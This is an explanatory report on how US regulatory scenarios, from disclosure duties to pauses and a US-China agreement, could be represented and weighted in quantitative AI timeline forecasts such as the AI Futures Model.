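# How US policy scenarios are represented in quantitative AI timeline models

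## What AI timeline models forecast and what they assume about policy

An AI timeline model gives a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence reaches some milestone, such as doing all of a company's programming or all of its AI research. The date matters to policymakers because it determines how long they have to act. The best-known current forecasts assume that no government or company deliberately slows the work down by much, so they leave out the effects of US law by design. To include them, a forecaster has to describe the sets of rules the United States might adopt, give each a probability, and estimate how many months each would add. It is unclear whether this would change the date much. One argument is that federal policy matters little compared with the supply of computing power, controls on chip exports and competition from abroad.

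### The milestones

Forecasters used to ask about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, but the answers depended heavily on the wording. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The group has mostly dropped the term "AGI" and uses narrower milestones.

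The earliest of these is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's model, an AC placed in a present-day company would do as much coding alone as the company's human coders would without AI, using at most 5% of the company's computing power.

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully replace human AI researchers as well. Besides coding, it has "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. To qualify, it must match a company in which every researcher is as good as the best one, using only 1% of the company's computing power.

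Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. The test is whether it could automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The time between the AC and TED-AI is the takeoff period. Artificial superintelligence, a later milestone, exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional.

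All of these describe what an AI could do, not what anyone is permitted to do with it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) separates the time until a system with given capabilities exists from the time until it affects the physical world. This distinction matters for policy because a law that kept a finished SAR off the market would not change the SAR date, while a law that limited the computing power available to train one could.

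### From inputs to a range of dates

These models depend mainly on three inputs. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. Algorithmic progress is the discovery of methods that reach the same ability with fewer operations. Research labor is the work of finding those methods, done by people and increasingly by AI.

Modelers combine the first two into effective compute:

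E(t) = C(t) × S(t)

Here C(t) is the training compute available at time t, and S(t) is software efficiency relative to some base year. If a company trains with three times as many operations and uses methods that need half as many for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, or a thousandfold over three years. Research labor enters through S(t), because more or better researchers raise software efficiency faster. In most models, though, each gain takes more effort than the last.

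The modeler then estimates R, the effective compute that a milestone requires. The milestone arrives when E(t) first reaches R. Since nobody knows R or the future growth rates, the modeler gives each a range, draws values from the ranges many times, and calculates an arrival date for each draw. If the milestone arrives before 2028 in 30% of the draws, the model's probability for "before 2028" is 30%.

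Effective compute is less well defined than the formula suggests. Measuring software efficiency means comparing how much compute two methods need to reach equal capability, which requires a measure of capability. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that a single number for training compute is an increasingly doubtful guide to what a system can do. They now display the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points.

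The same update includes a model simple enough to work by hand. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The model assumes that uplift minus one, the part due to AI, grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the AC milestone. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derived from surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic, the same calculation gives November 2027, half a year earlier. None of the three inputs represents a law, so a rule could change the forecast only by changing one of them, most obviously by lengthening the doubling time.

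Forecasters usually report a distribution by three of its points. The median is the date with equal probability on either side. The 10th percentile is the date with a one-in-ten chance that the milestone comes earlier, and the 90th percentile leaves a one-in-ten chance that it comes later. In August 2026 the three forecasters gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
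|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have almost the same early end, but their late ends are forty years apart. Lifland's distribution extends about two and a half years before its median and more than forty years after it, because progress can stall for many reasons but its speed is limited. The same policy delay looks smaller in a wider forecast. A rule that delayed the AC by 12 months would shift Kokotajlo's forecast by nearly a third of the distance between his 10th and 90th percentiles, but the shift would barely be noticeable against Lifland's range.

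### Where earlier models put regulation

The modern line of models starts with "biological anchors", a draft report that the researcher Ajeya Cotra released in 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra asked when a developer could afford the compute to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She estimated the requirement from the human brain, using six ways of counting the computation that went into "training" it. The smallest count, about 10²⁸ operations, covers one brain from birth to age 32, and she gave it 5% of the weight. The largest, about 10⁴¹ operations, covers every nervous system since the first neurons evolved, and she gave it 10%. She gave 65% to three estimates for training a neural network with the brain's processing power. These ranged from about 10³² to 10³⁷ operations, depending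 on how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. She gave another 10% to a count tied to the size of the human genome, and the last 10% to the chance that all six were far too low.

On the supply side, Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on a single training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. The model gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

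Cotra excluded outside events that might hamper development from the calculation. She mentioned regulation only in her comments on the result, where she argued that the model makes early dates look too likely because it misses unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation. She did not estimate how much this should change the forecast. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to 2040, with 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050, and again listed possible regulation among the reasons for a longer timeline. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on her original report, a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, even though many of Cotra's assumptions held up well.

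Tom Davidson's takeoff model of January 2023 kept Cotra's way of setting the requirement but changed how progress toward it was modeled. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson notes that Cotra had algorithms and hardware improve at steady exponential rates, whereas he let AI itself alter the pace. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes two feedback loops. In the first, impressive demonstrations draw in investors, who pay for larger training runs. This loop starts at a definite point, which Davidson called "wakeup time". In the second, AI does a growing part of the research. To model that, Davidson divided research and development into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them.

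With Davidson's original settings, the model gave AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that the same model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later model from the research group Epoch AI, follows the same method and gives 2034 with its median settings. In both models, the date depends on training compute, the share of tasks AI can do, and the labor and compute used in research. Regulation can affect any of these. For instance, a cap on training runs would reduce training compute, and a limit on the experiments a company may run would reduce the labor and compute used in research.

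The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, based its forecast on measured AI performance instead of comparisons with the brain. It started from the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take, and METR, an AI evaluation organization, tracks the results. The forecasters guessed what time horizon an Automated Coder would need and converted that into effective compute. They then simulated how much coding AI speeds up research until a SAR arrives, and how far AI improves itself after that. By August 2026 they had added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, coding uplift and company revenue, and they gave uplift the most weight.

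Another change that August, more important for policy, was to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly, because a better algorithm is of no use until someone has trained a system with it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the forecasters can now estimate the effect of policies that reduce the available compute to "pace" the frontier (deliberately move development more slowly than companies otherwise would). Regulation was a caveat on Cotra's result, whereas this model can include a rule that reduces compute in the calculation, though the user still has to specify the size and timing of the reduction.

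### The forecasts of November 2026

The dates in the table above were superseded in less than three months. In November METR estimated how fast Anthropic was making progress and how much of the speed-up was due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had given that pace a chance of less than 4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by moving their forecasts sharply earlier. All of them now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Simple extrapolations of several trends mostly put the SAR between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the AI Futures Model gives a median of February 2027 if the forecasters keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate.

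Mowshowitz accepts the evidence but draws a weaker conclusion from it. He puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

The November dates hold "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The group settled on a condition like this only in August, when it decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had not thought much about it and that some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. This makes the forecasts harder to compare over time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo's AC median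 moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between December and April, and by August it stood at November 2027. Most of that movement presumably reflects evidence about AI, but for any forecaster who had been allowing for slowdowns, some of it could come from the new condition.

The two wordings also differ in how they treat minor delays. Taken literally, "as fast as is technically feasible" excludes even a licensing procedure that delays a training run by three weeks, while "no substantial deliberate slowdown" allows it. The November wording is a more natural starting point for adding policy to the forecast, since some government rules are always in force and already affect the trends that the models extrapolate. Its weakness is the word "substantial", because a forecaster who adds a few weeks' delay for a minor rule may be counting a delay that the baseline already includes.

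The AI Futures Project calls its headline numbers "all-things-considered" forecasts, meaning that each forecaster has adjusted the model's output for factors the model leaves out, such as data shortages. However, since August those forecasts have assumed that nobody slows down. In this report, "all-things-considered" forecasts also account for the chance of a slowdown, while "no-slowdown" forecasts set that chance aside.

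### Two different questions

A forecast that assumes nobody slows AI development can give a very different date from one that takes everything into account, including possible slowdowns. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's policy scenario (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, so it isn't evidence that such a delay is likely. It does show that forecasters who expect very fast progress also think governments could delay superintelligence by a decade.

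Cotra's 2022 update drew a similar objection. Transformative AI would take over many decisions that people now make, and it is hard to believe that politicians, officials and voters would not intervene. Societies have tightly restricted nuclear power and human cloning. AI may even be easier to restrict if compute is the bottleneck, as Cotra's model assumes, because chips come from a few extremely expensive factories that governments can find and control. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, it would double the wait from 2020 implied by a median of 2040, and every forecast that assumed no such regulation would have omitted one of the largest influences on the date.

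Part of the dispute is about politics. People who doubt that regulation will have much effect argue that the public tends to react only after a technology has done visible harm, that most issues get caught up in party conflict, and that governments want powerful AI for themselves. The November forecasts make the first argument stronger than it was in 2022, because a legislature that needs two years to pass a law and put it into effect can miss a milestone due in 2027. They also make a 20-year delay less plausible, because governments would have to act within about a year and then keep the restrictions in place for two decades.

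A forecast that assumes no new restrictions is more useful to a legislator deciding whether to restrict AI, who needs to know what happens without the restriction. A date that includes the chance of the restriction doesn't help, because it depends on the choice the legislator is trying to make. It could also mislead. If forecasters expected Congress to act and moved their dates back, Congress might see the later dates and conclude that it didn't need to act. Lifland and his colleagues are in this position in November, when they follow their forecast with a call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. If governments and companies took the advice, the assumption of no restrictions would be false and the 2027 dates would no longer apply.

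Leaving policy out of a forecast also has a practical advantage. Trends in compute and coding uplift provide evidence about how fast AI can progress but almost none about what Congress will do. If a single date combines the two, a reader who disagrees with the political assumptions can't remove them. The AI Futures Project reasons similarly that the technically feasible date is more informative than an attempt to weigh various degrees of slowdown.

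Even on the objection's own terms, a conditional forecast misleads nobody if it states its condition. But a family, pension fund or army planning for the 2030s should not rely on a no-slowdown forecast, because it needs a date that takes everything into account, including possible slowdowns. A no-slowdown forecast is also harder to check. If a serious slowdown happens, the condition is false, and nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

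Converting a no-slowdown forecast into an all-things-considered one requires estimating how likely a policy is and how much it would change the chance of TED-AI by a given date. Suppose, hypothetically, that the no-slowdown chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 50%, the middle of the November range, and that there is a 20% chance that a strict US rule takes effect early in 2027. If the rule would certainly delay TED-AI past the end of 2027, the all-things-considered chance is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. If the rule would only lower the chance from 50% to 40%, the all-things-considered chance is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% = 48%, close to the 50% forecast that ignores policy.

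## Turning US policy into distinct scenarios

The last example gave a 20% chance to "a strict US rule", which is too vague to forecast. It could mean a licensing law for new chatbots or a ban on large training runs, and these would move the date of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by very different amounts. A forecaster instead needs mutually exclusive policy scenarios, each a defined set of US rules in force over a stated period.

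### What makes a scenario usable

Scenarios have to exclude each other because of how they enter the calculation. If s stands for a scenario, the all-things-considered chance of reaching a milestone by some date is

P(milestone by date) = Σ P(s) × P(milestone by date, given s)

The probabilities P(s) must add up to 1. They won't if two scenarios overlap, or if some possible future belongs to none of them.

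Scenarios can easily overlap by mistake because real laws combine provisions. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 30% chance to a law requiring approval before release, 15% to a law limiting AI research inside companies, and the remaining 55% to neither. If the first two figures both include a 10% chance of a law that does both, the forecaster has counted that 10% twice, and the chance of neither is actually 65%. The simplest fix is to classify each law by its strictest provision, which gives 15% to limits on research, 20% to approval alone and 65% to neither.

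For the scenarios to cover all cases, the loosest one must include everything the others leave out, even laws that speed up AI, such as a law that shortens data center permitting. A forecaster who thinks acceleration is likely should split that scenario in two.

The date a policy takes effect matters as much as its content. If a SAR is expected in 2027, a rule that takes effect in January 2027 and the same rule taking effect in mid-2028 are different scenarios.

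The most useful label for a policy scenario is the input to the timeline model that the rules would change, such as training compute. A bill's name is a poor label because the bill's contents can change. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act barred states from placing certain new duties on developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place. A forecast about "the FRONTIER Act" could therefore refer to either version. The party in power is also a poor label, since two Democrats and a Republican wrote the strictest of the current proposals.

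### A ladder of six scenarios

The scenarios below run roughly from loosest to strictest. "Internal use" means a company's use of its own unreleased models, especially for coding and AI research.

| Scenario | What the rules demand | Binds training? | Binds internal use? | Binds public release? | Model input it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No binding rule | Nothing beyond voluntary promises | No | No | No | None |
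| Disclosure and testing duties | Companies publish safety plans, test models and report incidents | No | No | Barely | Almost none |
| Approval before public release | A regulator clears each model before customers get it | No | No | Yes | Revenue, and later the compute it buys |
| Limits on training or internal AI research | Caps on training runs, on experiments or on the research AI may do | If the cap covers it | If the cap covers it | Not necessarily | Training compute, or research compute and labor |
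| Domestic pause | US companies stop building more capable models | Yes | Yes, for new models | Yes, for new models | All of them, in the United States |
| US-China agreement | Both governments enforce limits that the other can check | Yes | Usually | Depends on the terms | The same inputs, in both countries |

The order is less clear at the top, because an agreement with China binds more companies than a domestic pause does but could set looser limits. Any future with a working agreement belongs in the last row, whatever else US law requires.

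If a model fails a required test, an approval rule stops its release, while a testing duty lets the company carry on once it has run the test and perhaps published the result.

Even an approval rule may not affect progress toward the milestones. An Automated Coder does its most important work inside the company that built it. The company trains a model, its engineers use the model to find better algorithms, and they train the next model with those algorithms, all of which they can do without customers. Release matters indirectly, because sales pay for chips and because impressive products attract investors, which is the first feedback loop in Davidson's model. A month's wait for approval would hardly affect sales or investment, though a year's refusal might. Holding back a release could even speed up progress for a while, since chips that would have served customers could be used for research.

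A law that let a company train an Automated Coder but forbade the company to use it internally wouldn't change the Automated Coder date. It would lengthen the takeoff period, because the AI could not speed up the research that leads to Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

The last three rows are all forms of pacing, and *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes several domestic versions. For most forecasts of a SAR or of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the important boundary on the ladder is between approval before release and limits on training or internal research. Much of the recent activity in Washington stops short of such limits.

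### Where US policy stood in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Scenario if it took full effect |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | Disclosure and testing duties |
| White House review and accord with AI companies | Voluntary | Approval before public release, if it became compulsory |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Proposed in the House | Disclosure and testing duties, plus a power to block dangerous models |
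| MONITOR Act | Announced in the Senate on December 3 | Approval before public release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2 | Limits on training or internal AI research, if the regulator used its powers |
| Public Citizen and others against five AI companies | Filed November 12 | Domestic pause, for those companies |

Only the first row is binding law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks (a company's written plans for handling dangerous capabilities) and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, is about a year old, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still discusses the choices the state faces in implementing it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws count a risk as catastrophic only if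 the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident, which excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents.

Several leading companies are based in California, so the United States is already in the disclosure scenario, and the no-slowdown baseline includes any delay these state laws cause. The "no binding rule" scenario now describes a future in which Congress overrides those laws and passes nothing comparable.

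Congress might also override the states and tighten the rules at the same time. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would cancel state AI laws and give the federal government power to stop a release. Under the strictest-provision rule, the draft belongs in the approval-before-release scenario, although it would also deregulate in part.

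Executive policy is harder to assign to a scenario. In June President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, and Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes participation as voluntary. In September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" covering independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the arrangement self-regulation. On December 3 the White House and the companies set deadlines for the commitment's four main goals. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, with control standards and board reviews to follow in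 January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the accord is still nonbinding.

On paper, the federal government imposes no binding rule of this kind, but Hashim and colleagues write that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If so, companies are waiting for a clearance that no statute requires. Whether the review is voluntary or compulsory probably matters little for a SAR date, because both kinds affect release. It matters more for forecasting when customers will get a model.

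### The bills and the lawsuit

The three proposals in Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it establish a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. But they would affect research inside companies very differently.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest, with no binding federal safety standards. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains, though, that in an emergency the July bill would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict even models that a company used only internally. The official title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* likewise covers the development of frontier AI as well as its deployment. Disobeying an order would have carried a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, or about $3.7 billion over a year, and willful violations would have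 been crimes. The developer could have demanded a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order.

An emergency power to halt AI models doesn't delay AI development until it is used, so a forecaster should split a law that contains one into two scenarios. If the power goes unused, the law should be grouped with disclosure and testing duties. It should be grouped with limits on internal research if the Secretary halts a leading company's internal models, but only for as long as the order lasts.

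Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the checks. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement on December 3. The bill is the clearest example of a proposal that sounds severe but might not change the date of a SAR.

The SAFE AI Act goes further than either. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline in November, and Targeted News Service dates the discussion draft to December 2. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or the inputs to development. It could also require a set level of human oversight,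 which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

Most of these measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it and the president signed it on January 3, 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a SAR in 2027. Only the emergency authority would begin soon enough to affect that forecast, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) reserves it for serious and immediate danger. The law therefore needs one entry for its first 18 months and another for the period after. The second entry counts as a limit on research only if CAISI sets such a limit.

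January 3 is also the day the current Congress ends. Bills it hasn't passed lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. Over the summer, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The July FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). A forecaster who treats a bill as a law leaves out the waits for the vote, the signature and the start date, any of which could be longer than the time left before the milestone.

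The November lawsuit seeks more than any of the bills. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices. The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The complaint itself doesn't restrict the companies, but an injunction could take effect much faster than a statute. It would bind only the five defendants, so a US company outside the case could continue, and a forecaster would have to estimate how far behind that company was.

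### Rules that exist but don't bind

A law can be in force and still change little if the agency carrying it out lacks capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a regulatory blueprint from OpenAI that would require models to pass through a testing gate. It argues that the gate would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed, and the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier companies to check, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar complaint in its title.

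Weak enforcement can lengthen a delay as well as shorten it. If developers may release an AI model unless the regulator objects within 30 days, an understaffed agency will let nearly everything through. If they must wait for approval, the same agency will build up a backlog, and the delay could be longer than Congress intended. A scenario should therefore specify what happens when the regulator does nothing.

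Forecasters sometimes account for weak enforcement by shortening the delay they assume a policy causes, which can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive in September 2027 without a limit on research. The limit would delay it by 12 months if enforced and not at all if ignored, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The chance that it arrives before 2028 is then 50%. If the forecaster uses the average delay of six months instead, the arrival date becomes March 2028 and the chance falls to zero. Enforced and unenforced versions of a rule should be separate scenarios, with the unenforced one lower on the ladder.

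### Two published sets of scenarios

Governments and researchers have drawn up AI scenarios before, mostly for other purposes. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, meant to help officials test their plans. The method dates from 2023, when the office chose five factors that were both important and uncertain and gave each two extreme outcomes, making 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition uses six factors: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labor displacement and global cooperation.

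In two of the new scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy it continues, and in Take-Off it accelerates until AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The scenarios therefore assume a pace of progress, which a timeline model is supposed to calculate. They also vary policy and technology together. Augmented Growth has effective international standards and Take-Off has a race that takes priority over safety, so comparing the two can't show how much the standards changed the pace.

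The scenarios are also not mutually exclusive. The office expects the real future to contain elements of all five and perhaps to move from one to another. It left out any action by the British government so that officials could test their own policies against the scenarios. These choices are sensible for a planning exercise, but they mean the five scenarios cannot be used as terms in a sum.

Plans A to D come closer to what a timeline model needs. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, sets out four ways the development of very advanced AI might go:

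| Plan | Who is in charge | What happens | Nearest place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US, China and other governments | An international agreement slows the takeoff period | US-China agreement |
| B | The US government, without a strong agreement | The US builds a lead of at least a year, then spends it on making AI safe | No limits at first, then limits or a pause |
| C | Companies with some concern for safety | The leaders gather compute to buy time for safety work later | Any of the first three scenarios |
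| D | Companies, with an unconcerned leader | Private labs race to superintelligence | Any of the first three scenarios |

The plans differ mainly in who decides and how worried they are. These distinctions suit a discussion of strategy but don't correspond closely to differences in law. Plans C and D can have identical US rules and differ only in the leading company's attitude. Plan B combines acceleration, a later slowdown and sabotage of rival projects, so a modeler would have to divide it into dated stages. None of the four plans closely describes a United States that paces its own companies without an agreement and without first trying to build a lead.

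### Whether to attach probabilities

Neither set of scenarios includes numerical probabilities. Marsh ranks Plan C or D as most likely and Plan A as least likely, and says that only a handful of people in Washington understood the subject as of 2025. The bills of 2026 may have changed that ranking. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside its scope.

The office's reason for not assigning probabilities is that policymakers face deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that calculating probabilities can't resolve it. A department that sees "5%" next to Take-Off may also stop preparing for it, even though being unprepared could do the most harm in that scenario.

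The objection is weaker against a ladder built on model inputs. The category "limits on training or internal AI research" would have covered the SAFE AI Act, even though nobody in the summer could have predicted the Act's text. A forecaster can estimate how likely it is that some law will restrict each input by a given date without imagining every possible law.

Leaving out scenario probabilities doesn't avoid the problem either, because a reader who wants a date has to supply them. The natural default is to treat all scenarios as equally likely, but then the answer depends on how the author divided them. With six scenarios, a domestic pause gets one-sixth, or about 17%. If the author splits it into a short pause and a long one, pauses get two-sevenths, or about 29%, even though the policy outlook is the same.

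A ranking is only slightly better than that, because the least likely of four exclusive plans can have any probability below 25%. Suppose the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 is 50% without a slowdown, as before, and that Plan A would certainly prevent it while the other plans would not change that chance. The overall chance is then 49.5% if Plan A has a probability of 1%, and 38% if Plan A has a probability of 24%. Marsh's ranking is compatible with both. Forecasters who give numerical probabilities can also check their calibration over a series of forecasts and improve, which they can't do with a list of "plausible" futures.

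So the office is right not to give odds for a set of stress tests, but a timeline forecaster can't leave them out. Deep uncertainty is still a good reason to use ranges and to date them. Even a fairly wide range may do little harm. Suppose a rule would certainly delay the milestone past 2027, and the forecaster can only place the rule's probability between 5% and 20%. The 50% chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 then falls to between 40% and 47.5%. That range is much narrower than the 35% to 65% range among the November forecasters, who had set policy aside.

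## Assigning probabilities to the scenarios

A scenario's weight is the probability that a set of rules is in force early enough to affect the milestone, so it depends on the milestone's date as well as on politics. Even if Congress were more likely than not to limit AI research by 2035, that limit could have a weight close to zero for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027.

### The parts of a weight

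Before a rule can slow anything, someone with the authority has to adopt it and its start date has to arrive. It also has to survive the courts and any later government that dislikes it, and an agency has to enforce it. If T is the time until the milestone and L is the lag between adoption and the start date, the weight is

w(T) = P(adopted by T − L) × P(survives, given adopted) × P(enforced, given adopted and surviving)

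The lag has no probability of its own in this formula. It shortens the time that legislators have to act.

Here is an illustrative example. Suppose that in each year there is a 20% chance that Congress enacts a limit on AI research, if it hasn't already done so, and that the limit starts 18 months after enactment, as most of the SAFE AI Act would. Leave repeal, courts and enforcement aside for now. If the milestone is 12 months away, the weight is zero, because a law signed tomorrow would start six months too late. If the milestone is 36 months away, Congress has the first 18 months in which to act, and the weight is 1 − 0.8^1.5, or about 28%. The same formula gives the other entries here:

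| Time to milestone | No lag | 6-month lag | 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| 24 months | 36% | 28% | 11% |
| 36 months | 49% | 43% | 28% |
| 60 months | 67% | 63% | 54% |

When a milestone is near, the lag matters more than the chance of enactment. If the milestone is 12 months away, doubling the yearly chance of enactment from 20% to 40% leaves the weight in the 18-month column at zero, while cutting the lag to six months instead raises it to 11%. If the milestone is 60 months away, the chance of enactment matters more. Doubling it raises the weight from 54% to 83%, while the shorter lag raises the weight only to 63%.

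Since nobody knows T, a simulation should calculate a separate weight for each milestone date it draws. Suppose a forecaster thinks the milestone is equally likely to be 12 or 60 months away. The average weight is 27%, but the rule never binds in the 12-month case and binds more than half the time in the 60-month case, so applying 27% to both would be wrong. Such a law delays the late end of the forecast without changing the early end.

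A scenario's weight can also collapse when AGI forecasts change, even without any policy news. In February 2026, the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic added a note to his older post *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, putting his median date for AGI at the end of 2029. His next note, added by November 17, gave a median of around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, mainly because of METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic. The illustrative law has a weight of about 41% if AGI arrives on his February median date, but zero if it arrives on his November one.

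### The political calendar

The constant 20% is unrealistic because the chance of passing a law depends on who holds office. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press count of at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts flipped. *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* (Landers, 2026) reports that President Trump has promised both to use his veto and to work with Democrats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a law limiting AI research would still need either his signature or many Republican votes.

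Neither the president nor Congress is easy to predict on AI policy. In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", then signed the voluntary accord with the AI companies on the 29th. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) also report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but warned that regulation might not come quickly.

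The election probably raised the chances of the milder scenarios more than those of the strict ones. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026), a blogger back from a conference there, thinks Congress might pass a bipartisan AI safety bill next session but describes most existing bills as more modest than pacing or pausing AI development.

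Several dates matter for a law with an 18-month lag:

| Date | Event | Consequence for the weight |
|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2027 | The new Congress sits | Democrats set the agenda in both chambers |
| July 20, 2027 | 18 months before the next inauguration | A law signed after this date starts under the next president |
| July 2028 | Earliest start for a law signed in January 2027 | The law can't affect anything that happens before then |
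| November 7, 2028 | Presidential and congressional elections | Voters may elect a government that opposes the law |
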